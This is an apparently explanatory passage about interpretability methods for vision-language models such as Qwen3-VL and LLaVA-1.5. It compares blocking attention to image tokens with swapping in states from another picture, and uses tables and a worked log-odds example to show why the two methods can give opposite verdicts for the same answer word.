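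The errors suggest that the model relied on the conversation when neither the question nor the later tokens could receive information from the image. On one set of pictures, 43 of 67 wrong answers stated that the object from the first question was the only one present. On another set, every answer was "0" if the block began within the first 32 tokens.

In InternVL3-14B, the difference was small unless the block began at the start of the answer. How long the question's stored states matter therefore depends on the model.

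A near-zero score for a late word may therefore mean only that predicting it didn't depend on reading the image again at that position. Removing the image from the input, or using Gupta and colleagues' total blocking, would also remove image information from the question's states, but not from the words of the prefix.

### Scores with little room to fall

Sometimes a drop is small because accuracy was already close to chance. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to count objects at a given angle, its direct answers were right 22% of the time, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. No block could have lowered accuracy by much, and Osaka and colleagues draw no conclusion from the result.

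A clearer case comes from Salazar and colleagues, who asked the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 where one generated shape was in relation to another. Blocking the flow of information from the image to the question's words lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, from 28.5% to 24.8%. Accuracy was also 24.8% with a black picture, so the block had removed everything the picture contributed.

Averages can also hide large drops. When Chen and colleagues made the image unreadable after the first turn of 2,064 conversations about photographs, the average penalty (the fall in log probability) was 0.32 nats per token. In the quarter of conversations with the lowest penalties, the model predicted the later answers better without the image, and the penalty averaged −0.22. In the quarter with the highest penalties, it averaged +0.97. A small average can therefore mean that all the answers barely use the image,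 or that some depend on it heavily while others are predicted better without it.

### Swapping the image instead of blocking it

Blocking a connection may not lower a word's probability if another connection carries the same information, as in the invented probabilities for "phone", so blocking can't show whether the model normally uses the blocked one. Swapping in the stored states from a different picture partly solves this problem. The connection stays open but carries different information, and the answer shows whether the model follows that information.

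Osaka and colleagues recoloured the objects in the relevant quarter of a picture to change the correct count. They let the model begin its answer with the original picture, then replaced the keys and values at the image positions in every layer with those from the recoloured one. They left the states of the question and the words already written unchanged. The model gave the new picture's count more often when they made the swap before the answer had stated a colour, but not when they made it after the answer had stated enough colours, which agrees with the results from blocking.

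Swapping also allows controls that blocking doesn't, because an attention block has no harmless version to compare with. Putting a picture's own states back in place changed no token in any of 59 answers. Using states from a picture with one irrelevant object recoloured lowered accuracy by 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6) when the question tokens could attend to the image, and did not change it when they couldn't. Swapping itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the changed counts.

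Salazar and colleagues instead swapped the internal vectors for the question's words, using pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a circle in one and a square of the same colour and position in the other. While Qwen3-VL-4B processed the first picture, they replaced these vectors in all layers with those from the second. The image tokens then indicated a circle, and the question's words, if they held the shape at all, indicated a square. The table shows whether the answers matched the image tokens or the question's words, alongside the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from blocking attention in two ways, each in all layers.

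| Task | Followed the image tokens | Followed the question's words | Last position can't read the image | Question's words can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a generated shape | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name an object in a photograph | 97% | 3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Locate a generated shape | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locate an object in a photograph | 10% | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |
| Relate two generated shapes | 2% | 98% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
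| Relate two objects, mostly in photographs | 9% | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |

The last column fits the patching results fairly well, since the tasks with the largest drops are the ones where answers followed the question's words. The column before it doesn't fit, because blocking the direct route lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on any task, including those where nearly every answer followed the image tokens.

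Patching gave similar results in Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Rewording the questions didn't change which side the answers followed. For naming objects, however, listing the possible answers in the prompt did, and swapping the question's vectors in the middle layers then often changed the answer. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that visual information collects at the answer options when the question contains them.

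### One word, two verdicts

In the first row of the table, blocking and patching give opposite results for the same word. The picture shows a circle, and Qwen3-VL-4B answers "circle". With a black picture it would be right 24.5% of the time, about chance for four shapes, so the word depends on the image. Yet blocking the last position's access to the image changes nothing, and neither does blocking the question words' access. Patching, however, traces the word to the image tokens in all 200 pairs.

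In a third experiment, which helps explain this, Salazar and colleagues gave the model random noise instead of a picture and replaced the vectors for the question's words with those from a run on the real picture. The model ranked the right shape first in all 400 cases. The vectors for the question's words therefore contained information about the shape, even though the model's answer matched the image tokens when the two disagreed. For objects in photographs, the model was right 82% of the time with noise and 92% with a black or white picture.

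This is consistent with the results for the mug and the clock, where the stored text was a reply about something else and held no reliable trace of an unstated fact. The stored text here was the question about the shape itself, and the model had processed the picture at the positions of those words in the same run.

A calculation with invented numbers reproduces both conclusions. Suppose the model is choosing between "circle" and "square", and the log-odds of "circle" are the sum of each route's contribution. The direct route contributes 6 and the question's words contribute 2.

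| Test | Direct route | Question's words | Log-odds | Probability of "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +6 | +2 | 8 | 0.9997 |
| Direct route blocked | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Question's words blocked from the image | +6 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Question's words taken from the square picture | +6 | −2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Image tokens read by the last position taken from the square picture | −6 | +2 | −4 | 0.02 |

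Blocking the direct route lowers the probability of "circle" by 12%, but sending the square through the same route lowers it by 98%. The first test would rank "circle" among the words that barely depend on the image, while the second would rank it among the words that depend on it most.

Both results are correct. The block shows that the model would still write "circle" if the last position couldn't read the image, while the swap shows that it would write something else if that position read a different image. The block result is the one needed for deleting image tokens to save computation, and the swap result is the one needed for finding where the word came from in the ordinary run.

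Salazar and colleagues go further and conclude that naming shapes relies entirely on the direct route, but the calculation suggests a weaker conclusion. A quarter of the evidence for "circle" came through the question's words, but the image tokens determined the answer because their signal was stronger. Patching shows which route determines the answer when the two support different answers. In an ordinary run, both support the same answer and may contribute to it.

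They also describe the model as rerouting when one route closes. In the calculation, nothing reroutes, because the question's words contribute the same 2 with or without the block, and that is enough. In the real model, closing the direct route can't change what the question's words contain, since they come before the last position and never read from it. Only the last position can change, and it does so partly because the block shifts more of its attention weight to the question's words. This side effect can shrink a drop as well as exaggerate it.

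These answers were one token long, or the researchers scored only the first token. They also tried starting the answer for the model with words such as "It is a" and swapping the vectors for those words too, and they found the same pattern. But "It is a" contains no visual detail. In a caption, the earlier words may well carry more of the image information than the question does.

### Whether the block distorts the model

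An experimenter can test the effect of the extra weight on the remaining connections. In the first version of their paper, Osaka and colleagues added an empty slot that took up the attention the image would have received, so the other weights did not grow. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy still held up when they blocked the later layers and fell when the block reached earlier ones. In a second check, they also blocked attention from the question tokens to the image in the same layers, in case the question was passing on fresh information, and found the same pattern. Neither effect seems to explain the result for this model when it counts by colour.

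The results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 are more puzzling. It named every generated shape correctly, and Salazar and colleagues found by patching that it, too, took the shape from the image tokens. Blocking the last position from the image lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. But blocking the question's words from the image lowered it from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with a black picture. If the last position reads the shape from the image tokens, it isn't obvious why the question's words need access to the image.

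This may be because patching detects only what differs between the two pictures. Both show one coloured shape in the same place on a white background, so the question's words could hold this shared information in either run, and the last position might need it to find the shape. Blocking would remove this information, but patching would leave it intact. Alternatively, blocking may damage the question's vectors. Both explanations were also possible when LLaVA-1.5 described pigeons as a person in a tie.

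One could separate these explanations by replacing the question's vectors with ones from a run on a different kind of picture, such as a street scene, while leaving every connection open. If the model still named the shape, the question's words didn't need to hold anything about this picture, and damage from the block would be the more likely explanation. If it failed, shared information would be more likely, though a mismatched picture can disrupt a model too. Even plain noise can do this. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and asked Qwen3-VL-4B where the shape was, its most probable answer was "now" all 400 times.
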